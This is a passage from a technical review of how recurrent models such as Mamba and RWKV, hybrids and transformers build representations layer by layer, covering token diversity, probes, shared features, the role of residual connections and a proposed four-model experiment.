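A more basic problem is that the ratio penalises zigzags much more than jumps, so a model whose representations changed only in the last layer would count as very steady. If a number stays at 0 for 23 layers and jumps to 3 at the 24th, only one midpoint is off, by 1.5. The local variation is then 1.5 / 23 = 0.065 and the global variation is 0.59, which gives a ratio of 0.11, lower than that of any 24-layer model in the table.

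### Are the updates small?

One can test the size of the updates by comparing the direction of the stream before and after each layer. The first version of the paper by Hoang and colleagues, from October 2025, made this comparison for four models. In two transformers, the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers was mostly 90–100%, dropping to about 70% at the end. In Mamba-2 2.7B it was only 20–40% over the first 51 blocks, and in Mamba-2.8B it fell to zero or below in places. An update that lowers the similarity to 30% must be at least 95% as long as the stream itself, so on these figures Mamba's updates would not be small.

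The revised version makes this hard to believe. In the first version, the variation figures for Mamba-2.8B give a ratio of 0.53, about four times the revised ratio, while the figures for the transformers hardly changed between versions. The first version may have recorded what each Mamba block adds to the residual stream instead of the stream itself. That could explain the higher ratio, since successive additions could easily point in unrelated directions. The revised version defines its recorded vectors as the residual stream, so its figures are safer to use.

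### How different the tokens stay from one another

The stream can also change by making the tokens of a text more alike or less alike. To measure this, Hoang and colleagues stack the token vectors at one layer into a matrix and compute its singular values σ(k), which give the extent of the data along a set of perpendicular directions. With p(k) for each singular value's share of their sum,

effective rank = exp(−Σ p(k) log p(k))

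Effective rank essentially counts the directions in use, giving weaker ones less weight. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, and a single nonzero one gives 1. Values of 3 and 1 are shares of 0.75 and 0.25 of their sum, which give an effective rank of about 1.75.

Averaged over seven collections of text, the diversity of representations peaked at nearly the same level in recurrent models and transformers, at 49% and 48% of the maximum possible rank. At the output, the recurrent models kept 55% of their peak diversity and the transformers kept 87%.

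The recurrent models varied widely around their average. The Mamba and Mamba-2 models kept 30–36%, two versions of Mamba-3 kept 48% and 64%, and RWKV-7 kept 63%. DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, which are also recurrent, kept 93% and 92%, more than most of the transformers. A recurrent token mixer therefore doesn't necessarily make tokens alike at the output.

This measure compares only the peak with the output, so it misses any dip between them that recovers. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) found such a dip in Pythia-410M with a related measure, the entropy of the tokens in a prompt, and a flatter curve in Mamba-370M. Skean and colleagues argue that left-to-right training causes the dip. BERT, which reads in both directions, shows little of it, while an image transformer trained to predict the next patch shows it too. These results only partly support their explanation,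 because Mamba is also trained on left-to-right prediction but has a flatter curve.

They also measured entropy inside Pythia's layers, before and after each addition to the residual stream. The attention and MLP outputs were only mildly compressed, and entropy dropped markedly after the addition. The residual connection is therefore involved in the dip, though Mamba has the same connection.

### The same models with random weights

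If architecture alone made Mamba's tokens alike, the same should happen before training. Hoang and colleagues tested this by replacing the weights of the large linear maps with random ones, using three standard schemes. They kept the normalisation parameters, the short convolutions and the learned decay rates. These are the average effective ranks at the output for news articles, as a share of the maximum:

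| Model family | Trained weights | Random weights, three schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 0.40 | 0.07–0.24 |
| Recurrent models | 0.27 | 0.59–0.63 |

With random weights instead of trained ones, the order reverses, and recurrent models keep tokens distinct while transformers make them alike. Transformers probably do this because random queries and keys give nearly uniform attention weights, so each position receives roughly an average of the earlier tokens. New 24-layer stacks showed the same contrast, with values of 0.16–0.27 for the transformer and 0.91 for Mamba.

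So the loss of diversity in trained Mamba models comes from training. Architecture still matters, because Mamba and Pythia learned from the same text and ended up different. It seems to determine both a model's diversity before training and the direction in which training changes it.

In the control, two of the schemes also randomised the token embeddings of the recurrent models but not those of the transformers, so Hoang and colleagues repeated the test on Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B with matched embeddings. Mamba still had the higher rank in every run, although the size of the gap changed by up to 83%. There are also exceptions among individual models, such as Qwen2.5-32B, which had a higher rank with one kind of random weights (0.585) than with its trained weights (0.363).

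### Reading the location of an answer

Hoang and colleagues used probes to test whether the stream contains what a task needs, which diversity does not measure. The probes are simple linear classifiers trained on the stream at the last token of the prompt. In one task, the prompt lists 35 pairs of random identifiers and asks for the partner of one of them. In the other, it contains 13 documents, one of which answers a question. The probe predicts where in the prompt the answer lies, choosing among 11 positions in the first task and seven in the second.

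Accuracy peaked before the output in every model on both tasks, usually between one-third and two-thirds of the way through the layers. A model needs the location only until it has found the answer, and the last layers have to produce the next token, so the drop in accuracy after the peak doesn't mean that the later layers undo useful work.

The probes did much worse on recurrent models when the answer was in the middle of the prompt:

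| Task | Chance | Transformers, middle | Recurrent models, middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier pairs | 9.1% | 88.2% | 40.7% |
| Documents | 14.3% | 51.7% | 15.2% |

When the answer was in a middle document, the recurrent models scored barely above chance, but both families exceeded 90% when it came last. A fixed-size state that favours recent tokens would produce this pattern, which is consistent with the mixer explanation. However, the probes read only the stream, and a recurrent state can contain words that are missing from the stream at the same token.

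Token diversity turned out to be a poor guide to these results:

| Model | Diversity kept at the output | Best probe accuracy, identifier pairs | Accuracy at the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8B | 30% | 70.7% | 47.1% |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 36% | 79.8% | 55.1% |
| RWKV-7 1.5B | 63% | 85.4% | 57.5% |
| DeltaNet-1.3B | 93% | 45.1% | 43.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 91% | 99.8% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63% | 100.0% | 99.7% |

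DeltaNet keeps almost all its diversity but has the worst peak probe accuracy, while Qwen keeps no more of its diversity than RWKV-7 and has nearly perfect peak accuracy. This is possible because the probe uses at most ten directions in the stream to choose among 11 positions, whereas effective rank averages over all the stream's directions.

The middle layers are also the most useful for other tasks. Skean and colleagues tested each layer's output on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one, by 2–16% on average, in both Mamba and transformers. Losing diversity does not necessarily hurt performance. An earlier study, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), found that lower entropy in the intermediate layers of Llama3-8B correlated with better scores on a broad knowledge exam (correlation −0.43).

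### Different overall shapes, similar neighbourhoods

The measures so far each describe one model. In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) compared the streams of different models directly. They used pairs of models that split text into tokens in the same way, such as Pythia with Mamba and Falcon with Falcon-Mamba.

Across about 500,000 token vectors, a single direction accounts for a large share of the variation in the transformers, while the variation in the Mamba models is spread more evenly across directions. The Mamba models also have a higher effective rank than the transformers at every depth except in the final layers. That exception agrees with the late loss of diversity that Hoang and colleagues found.

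The extra directions don't seem to let Mamba hold more information. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compressed one token's vector to a fixed width, replaced the original with its reconstruction, and measured how much the model's output changed. At each width, the change was similar in both architectures, except at Mamba's last layer, where it was much larger. They also trained probes, each limited to a set number of dimensions, to read facts such as a person's occupation or a country's continent. The probes needed about the same number of dimensions in Pythia and Mamba. Removing the directions with the most variation also hurt the probes about equally in both models, so facts are not concentrated in the transformers' dominant direction.

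The two architectures look alike at the scale of single tokens. For each of 10,000 tokens, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and measured the fraction that the models shared. This overlap was high between layers at the same relative depth, and the neighbourhoods changed similarly with depth in both models.

They also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among a set of inputs in one model with the pattern in another. Identical patterns score 1. Sentences expressing one kind of fact scored 0.78 on average, compared with 0.52 for general text. Word identity could explain part of the higher score, because they took each vector at the last token of the fact's object. If fifty sentences end in "Europe", both models could group them together because of that word alone.

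After only 4% of its training, when Pythia still had most of its learning to do, its neighbourhoods matched the finished Mamba's about as well as they matched the finished Pythia's. Neighbour overlap must therefore be insensitive to much of what separates a weak language model from a good one, which is another reason for caution.

### Shared features at matching depths

*Towards Universality* compares the contents of the stream in more detail using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item, or feature, ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as a particular suffix or topic. The study trained one dictionary of 24,576 features for each layer of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, then recorded when each feature was active over a million tokens of text.

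For each Pythia feature, the researchers found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most. These correlations averaged 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random seeds and 0.81 between two sets of dictionaries trained on the same Pythia. Changing the architecture made little more difference than changing the seed. The comparison slightly favors Mamba, because its 24 blocks offer twice as many candidate features as the second Pythia's 12 layers. The researchers repeated the experiment with RWKV and reached the same conclusion.

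Matching features usually appear at about the same relative depth in both models. A feature from layer l of Pythia's 12 layers most often matched one near block 2l of Mamba's 24. This is good evidence that the two kinds of model build up similar contents in a similar order, and it is more specific than any measure of smoothness.

But the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a digit. Features for more complex patterns typically correlated at 0.3 to 0.8. These lower correlations may reflect differences in how strongly two features respond to the same theme, or a real difference between the models. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) also found no systematic divergence between Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M. Only 0.02% of Mamba's features were distinct from Pythia's, and these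 seemed to involve rigid syntax. All these models are very small, and larger ones may have more of the complex features that are hard to match.

### What a steady path can hide

Small, consistent updates can destroy information as well as build it up. Suppose two tokens differ only in one number, and every block shrinks the difference by 1%. The first update removes 1% of the original difference and the second removes 0.99%, so consecutive updates are almost identical. After 300 blocks, only about 5% of the difference remains. Hoang and colleagues proved that a complete Mamba-2 block, with its recurrence active, can behave this way when applied repeatedly. They chose the weights by hand, so the proof doesn't show that trained models do this.

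The part of an update that matters may also be the smaller part. In *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, Yoo (2026) split each update in four Pythia models, a small GPT-2 and two Mamba models into a part that can be predicted from each token alone and a remainder. To make the prediction for a token vector, Yoo found similar vectors elsewhere and fitted a map from their values at one layer to their values at the next. In both the transformers and the Mamba models, the predicted update pointed in nearly the same direction as the real one, while the remainder often pointed more than 60 degrees away from it.

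Yoo then let the models continue from the predicted stream. The larger the remainder, the more the output changed, with average rank correlations of 0.80–0.91 in the Pythia models and 0.61 and 0.87 in the Mamba models. Yoo argues from this that the important computation is concentrated in the remainder. If so, measures such as the variation ratio mostly describe the less important part. The correlations don't quite establish Yoo's claim, since leaving out more of any update should generally change the output more. Random errors of the same length would be a useful comparison.

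Models with similar representations can also compute them differently. *Towards Universality* reports that when continuing a repeated pattern, Mamba-130M stores the link between two tokens one position later than a transformer does, even though most of the two models' features match. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu found that models with different architectures can perform similarly on tasks learned from examples in the prompt while their internals differ. They suspect that Mamba-2 uses a different mechanism from the one known in transformers.

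A better test of useful accumulation would relate the direction of each update to the model's prediction. Jastrzębski and colleagues did this for image classifiers by checking whether each update points in a direction that lowers the loss. The same calculation for every block of Mamba-2.8B and every layer of Pythia-2.8B would show how much each update improves the prediction, and whether the improvement is spread across the layers or comes from a few of them.

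## Attempts to separate residual connections from attention

Mamba and Pythia both have residual connections. When the two behave alike, residual connections may be the reason, but so may anything else they share, such as the task of predicting the next word. To find out whether residual connections matter, one has to compare models that have them with models that don't. Attention and residual connections can each be present or absent, which gives four kinds of model:

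| | Residual connections | No residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Pythia, Llama and nearly all other transformers | Experimental transformers with special starting weights or optimisers |
| No attention | Mamba, RWKV | Older stacked LSTMs, usually only a few layers deep |

(LSTMs, or long short-term memory networks, were the standard recurrent language models before transformers.)

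The comparisons of Mamba and RWKV with transformers are all within the left-hand column, so they test the effect of attention. Only a comparison across a row can test the effect of residual connections. Detecting a combined effect, such as residual connections mattering only in models with attention, requires all four kinds of model.

### Hybrids vary the mixer within one network

The attention and recurrent layers of a hybrid share their training data, tokeniser and residual stream, so comparing them avoids many of the differences between separate models. All the hybrids below have residual connections, so this comparison can test whether the layer-by-layer buildup of information depends on the type of mixer (attention or recurrence), but not whether it depends on residual connections.

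Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also examined Jamba2, a 3-billion-parameter hybrid of attention and Mamba layers. In this model, the direction that dominates the variation in transformers strengthens after each attention layer and fades over the following Mamba layers. Because this pattern repeats within one network, it is good evidence that attention strengthens the dominant direction. The paper is inconsistent about IsoScore, a measure that is higher when the variation is spread more evenly. It reports that IsoScore rises after attention layers, but also describes those layers as making the spread less even. The rise and fall of the dominant direction shows that the mixer affects the geometry of the residual stream, but not that it affects how predictions build up.

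When Abbes and colleagues removed layers from Zamba2-2.7B one at a time, the 9 attention blocks accounted for about 1.2% of the total damage each, against 2.0% for each of the 45 Mamba blocks. Depth could explain some or all of this gap, because Mamba blocks occupy both ends of the stack, where removal does the most damage in pure Mamba models. The attention blocks lie between positions 6 and 51 in a stack numbered from 0 to 53. If the first block accounted for 40% of the damage, the other 44 Mamba blocks would average 1.1% each, slightly less than the attention blocks. The first block's share was only 7–30% in the pure Mamba models, so closing the gap would probably take several high-damage blocks near the ends. Comparing each attention block with its immediate neighbours would help separate the effect of the mixer from that of depth.

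The most closely matched comparison is between Mamba-2 2.7B and Mamba2Attn-2.7B, a version with some attention layers. Both have 64 layers and learned from the Pile with the same tokeniser. Hoang and colleagues compared them on the variation ratio (lower is steadier), token diversity and probes for the location of an answer:

| Measure | Mamba-2 | Mamba2Attn |
|---|---|---|
| Variation ratio | 0.148 | 0.140 |
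| Token diversity kept at the output | 36% | 29% |
| Identifier pairs: best probe accuracy | 79.8% | 99.9% |
| Identifier pairs: accuracy at the output | 55.1% | 90.8% |
| Documents: best probe accuracy | 44.6% | 58.8% |
| Documents: accuracy at the output | 30.0% | 39.4% |

Attention makes the location of the answer much easier to read but hardly changes the variation ratio. This fits the mixer explanation, in which attention layers specialise in retrieval. The result is weaker evidence that the two models build up their predictions equally gradually, because sudden jumps barely affect the ratio.

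Hoang and colleagues also give a reason why the result of one attention layer can remain readable many layers later. Suppose we run a hybrid twice, with and without the update from one attention layer, and compare the streams. If each later block can change the difference between them by at most a share s of its size, then after k blocks the remaining fraction lies between

(1 − s)^k and (1 + s)^k

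With s = 0.05 and k = 10, at least 60% of the difference survives. This lower limit depends on the residual connection, which passes the difference on unchanged before the block adds its own effect. Without that connection, a block could erase the difference. So attention may retrieve the information while the residual connection preserves it. Hoang and colleagues proved the lower limit under the stated condition, which trained models may not meet.

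Hybrids do not generally fall halfway between recurrent models and transformers. Qwen3.5-2B and Falcon-H1-1.5B, which both have 24 layers, have variation ratios of 0.180 and 0.194, lower than any recurrent model or transformer of that depth in the study. RecurrentGemma-2B, with 26 layers, has a ratio of 0.318, which is higher than the value for a random walk. When the answer was in the middle of the prompt, the probes did better on hybrids than on transformers for identifier pairs (98% against 88%) but worse for documents (43% against 52%). On both tasks, they did far better on hybrids than on recurrent models.

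Each hybrid also has only one arrangement of attention layers. Dao and Gu found that moving these layers made little difference to perplexity, but moving them could still change which layers do the most damage when removed. Abbes and colleagues treat any claim about other ratios of attention to Mamba as extrapolation, because they studied the components of only one model. In some hybrids, the layers differ in more than the mixer. Nemotron 3.5, which Wang and Reid used, has mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few of many MLPs. A stronger test would be to train several copies of one hybrid with the attention layers in different places and check whether the damage moves with them.

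### Why attention usually needs residual connections

An attention layer outputs weighted averages of transformed token vectors. Averaging tends to make the tokens more alike, and without residual connections the original vectors are not added back. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved how quickly tokens can become alike in a stack that contains only attention.

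Let r measure how far the tokens are from being identical. For one head per layer, and with a constant that depends on the weights set to 1, the bound after L layers is

r(L) ≤ r(0)^(3^L)

If r starts at 0.1, it is at most 0.001 after one layer and one billionth after two. The exponent is 3 because the differences between tokens enter three times, through the queries, the keys and the values. As the tokens become more alike, their attention weights do too, which speeds up the collapse. The formula guarantees this collapse only for tokens that start close enough together, but in experiments the collapse was much more widespread.

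MLPs slow the collapse, while normalisation doesn't prevent it. Residual connections can prevent it because they let information skip layers. Dong and colleagues describe the output of a stack with residual connections as a sum over paths that go through attention in some layers and skip the rest. Since long paths make the tokens nearly identical, the useful information comes mainly from short ones. They conclude that the network behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks.

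This could help explain why removing a single layer usually has little effect on performance. A stack of 24 one-head layers has 276 paths that use exactly two layers, and only 23 of them go through any particular layer, so removing that layer leaves 92% of them intact.

Any residual network has such paths, but this reason for relying on short ones is specific to attention. In tests by Hoang and colleagues, recurrent stacks with random weights kept their tokens distinct, although those stacks had residual connections. So long paths may be more useful in Mamba than in a transformer. If so, the two architectures could tolerate losing a layer for partly different reasons.

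### Transformers without residual connections

In *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts*, He, Martens and colleagues (2023) confirmed the problem in a 36-block language model, whose training loss stalled at around 7.5 without residual connections, even with normalisation. They then got such models to train by choosing the starting attention weights so that tokens become similar only slowly from layer to layer.

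Suppose two token vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.40, and the next layer should raise it to only 0.42. The second token's new vector must then be about 0.99 times its old vector plus 0.02 times the first token's. At the start of training, attention therefore mostly copies each token's own information forward, which is part of what a residual connection does. But other matrices transform the copy, so later layers do not receive the original.

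With about five times as much training, the best of these models reached the same training loss as a standard transformer. He et al. also trained deeper versions. After 100,000 steps, a 72-block model had a higher loss than a 36-block one (3.25 against 3.12), but after a million steps its loss was lower (2.11 against 2.20). The extra layers evidently became useful with longer training, even without residual connections.

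In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) trained a 24-layer model without residual connections. They used orthogonal starting weights, which preserve the lengths of vectors, and an optimiser that accounts for the structure of each weight matrix. They also scaled the sharpness of attention according to depth. The model performed only slightly worse on language tasks than its counterpart with residual connections.

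Its internal values, however, stayed close to a bell curve, while the residual model developed a few extreme values. Ji and colleagues explain this with excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. If the numbers in a vector of width d are independent and a layer mixes them all evenly, their excess kurtosis shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d. A residual connection carries the original numbers forward, so the extreme values survive.

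Together with the Jamba2 result, this raises the possibility that the unusual geometry of transformers depends on both attention and residual connections. But the two studies measured different properties, one a dominant direction across token vectors and the other extreme values, and neither necessarily implies the other.

*Orthogonal Self-Attention* (2026) prevents collapse by forcing the matrix of attention weights to be orthogonal, so that mixing cannot reduce the number of independent directions among the tokens. The method does not work for left-to-right language models, because their attention weights on later tokens must be zero. An orthogonal matrix with that property has nonzero entries only on its diagonal, so each token could attend only to itself. A model that fills gaps in text using the text on both sides could in principle use the method.

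These experiments show that a deep transformer can work without residual connections. Their main results concern training, accuracy and compression, so they do not show whether such a model forms its predictions gradually. It could reach the same loss as a model with residual connections even if its layers contributed to the prediction very differently.

### Removing one type of residual connection at a time

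A transformer layer usually has separate residual connections around its attention and its MLP. Babariya (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers*, trained small models with either one missing. The 10-million-parameter models had 6 layers and learned to predict characters in Shakespeare, while the 124-million-parameter models had 12 layers and learned from web text. These were the lowest losses on held-out text:

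| Residual connections kept | 10 million parameters | 124 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.50 | 4.58 |
| Around attention only | 1.58 | 6.04 |
| Around the MLP only | 3.35 | 7.57 |
| Neither | 3.36 | 7.58 |

The residual connection around attention matters far more than the one around the MLP. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) cites a similar result for vision transformers, in which training failed without the attention connection but was only modestly worse without the MLP connection.

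In a further test, Babariya kept the residual connection around attention in the small model but allowed each character to attend only to itself. With no information from other positions, the model still reached a loss of 2.49. The models without this connection could use the whole context but did much worse, with a loss of about 3.35. They may have lost track of the current character, which by itself helps a good deal in predicting the next one. If so, one important function of the residual connection in a transformer is to preserve each token's identity while attention mixes in information from other tokens.

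Letting each layer also attend to one previous character reduced the loss from 2.49 to 1.57. Over six layers, this lets the model use information from up to six characters back. The lowest loss, 1.52, came with a window of four previous characters. This small task therefore depends mainly on nearby text, and a recurrence or a short convolution might do just as well. That makes the task a poor test of long-range retrieval, where transformers and recurrent models differ most.

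The results are also fragile. In Babariya's first implementation, removing either connection raised the small model's loss to about 3.35. Babariya later changed the attention code, how text was sampled for evaluation, and whether the input and output embeddings shared weights, but did not isolate which change mattered. An intermediate attempt to repeat the good result with only the attention connection gave an average loss of 2.59, with large variation between runs. The later runs, with eight random seeds for the small model and five for the larger one, are more reliable, but the larger model's loss without the MLP connection still ranged from 5.66 to 6.51 depending on the seed.

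### Recurrence without residual connections

Many early LSTM language models fed the output of each layer directly into the next, so they belong to the fourth kind of model. They make a poor comparison with Mamba because most had only two or three layers, too few to distinguish a prediction that forms gradually from one that forms in a single step. An LSTM adds new information to an old memory from token to token within a layer, which is irrelevant to whether the representation changes gradually from layer to layer.

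A Mamba stack without residual connections would be a better test. Removing the connection around each block would still leave a shortcut inside it, because the recurrence adds its current input, multiplied by a learned factor, directly to its output. The current token can therefore pass through the block even if the recurrent state has lost it. If transformers fail without residual connections mainly because they lose the current token, Mamba may depend less on those connections. Training versions with and without the internal shortcut would test this.

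### Weakening the connection instead of removing it

Residual connections need not be all or nothing. A more general rule is

h(l+1) = αh(l) + βF(h(l))

The usual residual connection has α = β = 1, and a network without one has α = 0. He and colleagues also tried settings in which α² + β² = 1, which controls the size of the stream. With their attention method, normalisation and this weaker connection, a 32-block model reached a perplexity of 24.0 after 50,000 steps, slightly better than the standard transformer's 24.7.

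With α = 0.9, only 12% of an update would remain directly in the stream after 20 further additions. Early layers could still influence the prediction, but later layers would have to renew the early layers' contributions. Training models with α between 0 and 1 would show whether gradual integration weakens steadily as the residual connection weakens. This would be more informative than comparing only α = 0 and α = 1, since a network with α = 0.5 may train without the special methods that α = 0 requires.

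Other designs change the residual connection itself. Hyper-connections maintain several parallel residual streams with learned mixing between them. Some models instead use attention over the outputs of earlier layers, so each layer can draw on them selectively. In these models, an update can be useful to later layers without being preserved in a single shared sum. If the residual explanation is right, these models should be able to concentrate computation in a few layers more easily.

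### What existing models can control for

Released models differ in more than their architecture, but some pairs control for more of the other differences than others do:

| Pair | What matches | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B | Training text, tokeniser, size, width of the stream | Number of layers, tied embeddings, separate MLPs |
| Pythia-2.8B and RWKV-3B | Training text, tokeniser, approximate size, number of layers, untied embeddings | Number of successive additions, length of training passages |
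| Mamba-2 2.7B and Mamba2Attn-2.7B | Training text, tokeniser, approximate size, number of layers | Attention in some layers |
| Mamba-2.8B and Qwen2.5-32B | Number of layers | Size, training text, tokeniser |
| Falcon-7B and Falcon-Mamba-7B | Tokeniser, approximate size | Training text, number of layers |

Pythia and RWKV are a good pair for comparing early lens readings, and Mamba-2 and Mamba2Attn are the best pair for testing what a few attention layers add. Qwen2.5-32B is useful only for measures that depend strongly on the number of layers.

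No pair in the table varies the residual connections. Hoang and colleagues call for new models trained on the same data and at the same scale, with different amounts and placements of attention. Such models would test the mixer explanation much better, but they would leave the residual and task explanations untested.

Most of these comparisons also use one trained copy of each model, so a small difference between two models may come from the random seed rather than the architecture, as the feature comparison in *Towards Universality* suggests.

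### An experiment that could decide

The experiment would centre on four language models with 24 layers each. Every layer would contain a token mixer followed by an MLP. The mixer would be softmax attention in two models and a recurrence like Mamba-2's, without the short convolution, in the other two. Only one of each pair would have residual connections. All four would have the same width, number of parameters, training text and tokeniser, and each would use separate input and output embeddings.

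The models being compared should also share an optimiser and the same kind of starting weights. Otherwise, an optimiser or starting weights needed only to train the models without residual connections might change how those models use their layers. Each kind of model should be trained with several random seeds. Since models without residual connections can take about five times as long to train, researchers should compare the models at the same loss rather than after the same number of steps.

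Two further models would test the other explanations. A residual transformer that fills gaps in text, using the words on both sides, would change the task while keeping attention and residual connections. A residual recurrent model whose mixing weights are the same for every text, as in older SSMs, would show whether the similarity between Mamba and transformers requires mixing that depends on the text.

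The usual logit lens test would be unfair to models without residual connections, because their layers don't need to keep information in the format the unembedding uses. A tuned lens would be fairer, with lenses on random-weight networks as a control. One could then calculate the largest share of the total improvement from any single layer. For example, if the loss falls by 6 over 24 layers, an even spread gives 0.25 per layer, or about 4%, while a layer that lowers the loss by 3 has a share of 50%.

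Experiments that remove layers need a similar correction, because without residual connections the next layer would receive its input in the wrong format. Instead of removing a layer, researchers could replace it with a linear map trained to approximate the layer's output from its input at the same token. They should do this in all the models, including those with residual connections. The damage would then measure what the layer contributes beyond what the linear map can reproduce.

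If only one of the explanations were right, the results should look like this:

| Explanation | The four main models | The two further models |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | Work is spread over many layers only in the two models with residual connections | Both spread the work too, since both have residual connections |
| Task | All four form predictions gradually and recall facts at the end of the name | The gap-filling model recalls facts elsewhere, or less consistently at the end of the name |
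| Mixer | Attention and recurrent models differ, with or without residual connections | The gap-filling model resembles the other attention models |
| Implicit attention | The recurrent models resemble the attention models | The recurrence with fixed weights differs from both |

A mixed result is more likely. For example, the recurrent model might form its predictions gradually with or without residual connections, while the attention model needs them to do so. Residual connections would then be necessary in transformers because attention makes tokens alike, but they would not be the general cause of gradual integration. Or residual connections might determine how evenly the layers contribute to a prediction, while the task determines at which word the model recalls a fact. The models could then have the same order of recall but differ greatly in how much removing a layer harms them.

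If a model without residual connections spreads its work unevenly, their absence may not be the direct cause, since the model might have learned a worse solution. Comparing models with the same loss reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because two models can make different errors at the same average loss. Testing several values of α would also help. If the work becomes more concentrated as α falls, even among models that train easily and perform equally well, poor training is an unlikely explanation.

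The lens and replacement tests could begin with models of about 100 million parameters, which are small enough to train many times. Tests of factual recall need larger models, because every model compared must recall the same facts correctly. A few hundred shared facts would be enough to repeat the Jordan and Pelé experiment in each model.
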